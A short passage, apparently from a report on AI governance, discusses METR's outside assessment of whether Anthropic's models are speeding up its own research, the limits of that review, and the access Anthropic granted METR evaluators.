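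These findings don't prove that Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, because METR's estimate of the pace is for October, and by then the company's strongest models were unreleased. But whether AI is accelerating a company's research depends on all the models its staff use, so a system card for one released model can't rule it out.

Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promises a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

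METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models. It could therefore examine Anthropic's scores in detail, but could not find out whether a better scaffold or a larger budget would have raised them. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Evaluators with this access could ask for the missing tests, such as a run of CoBench in which the model has to keep investigating.
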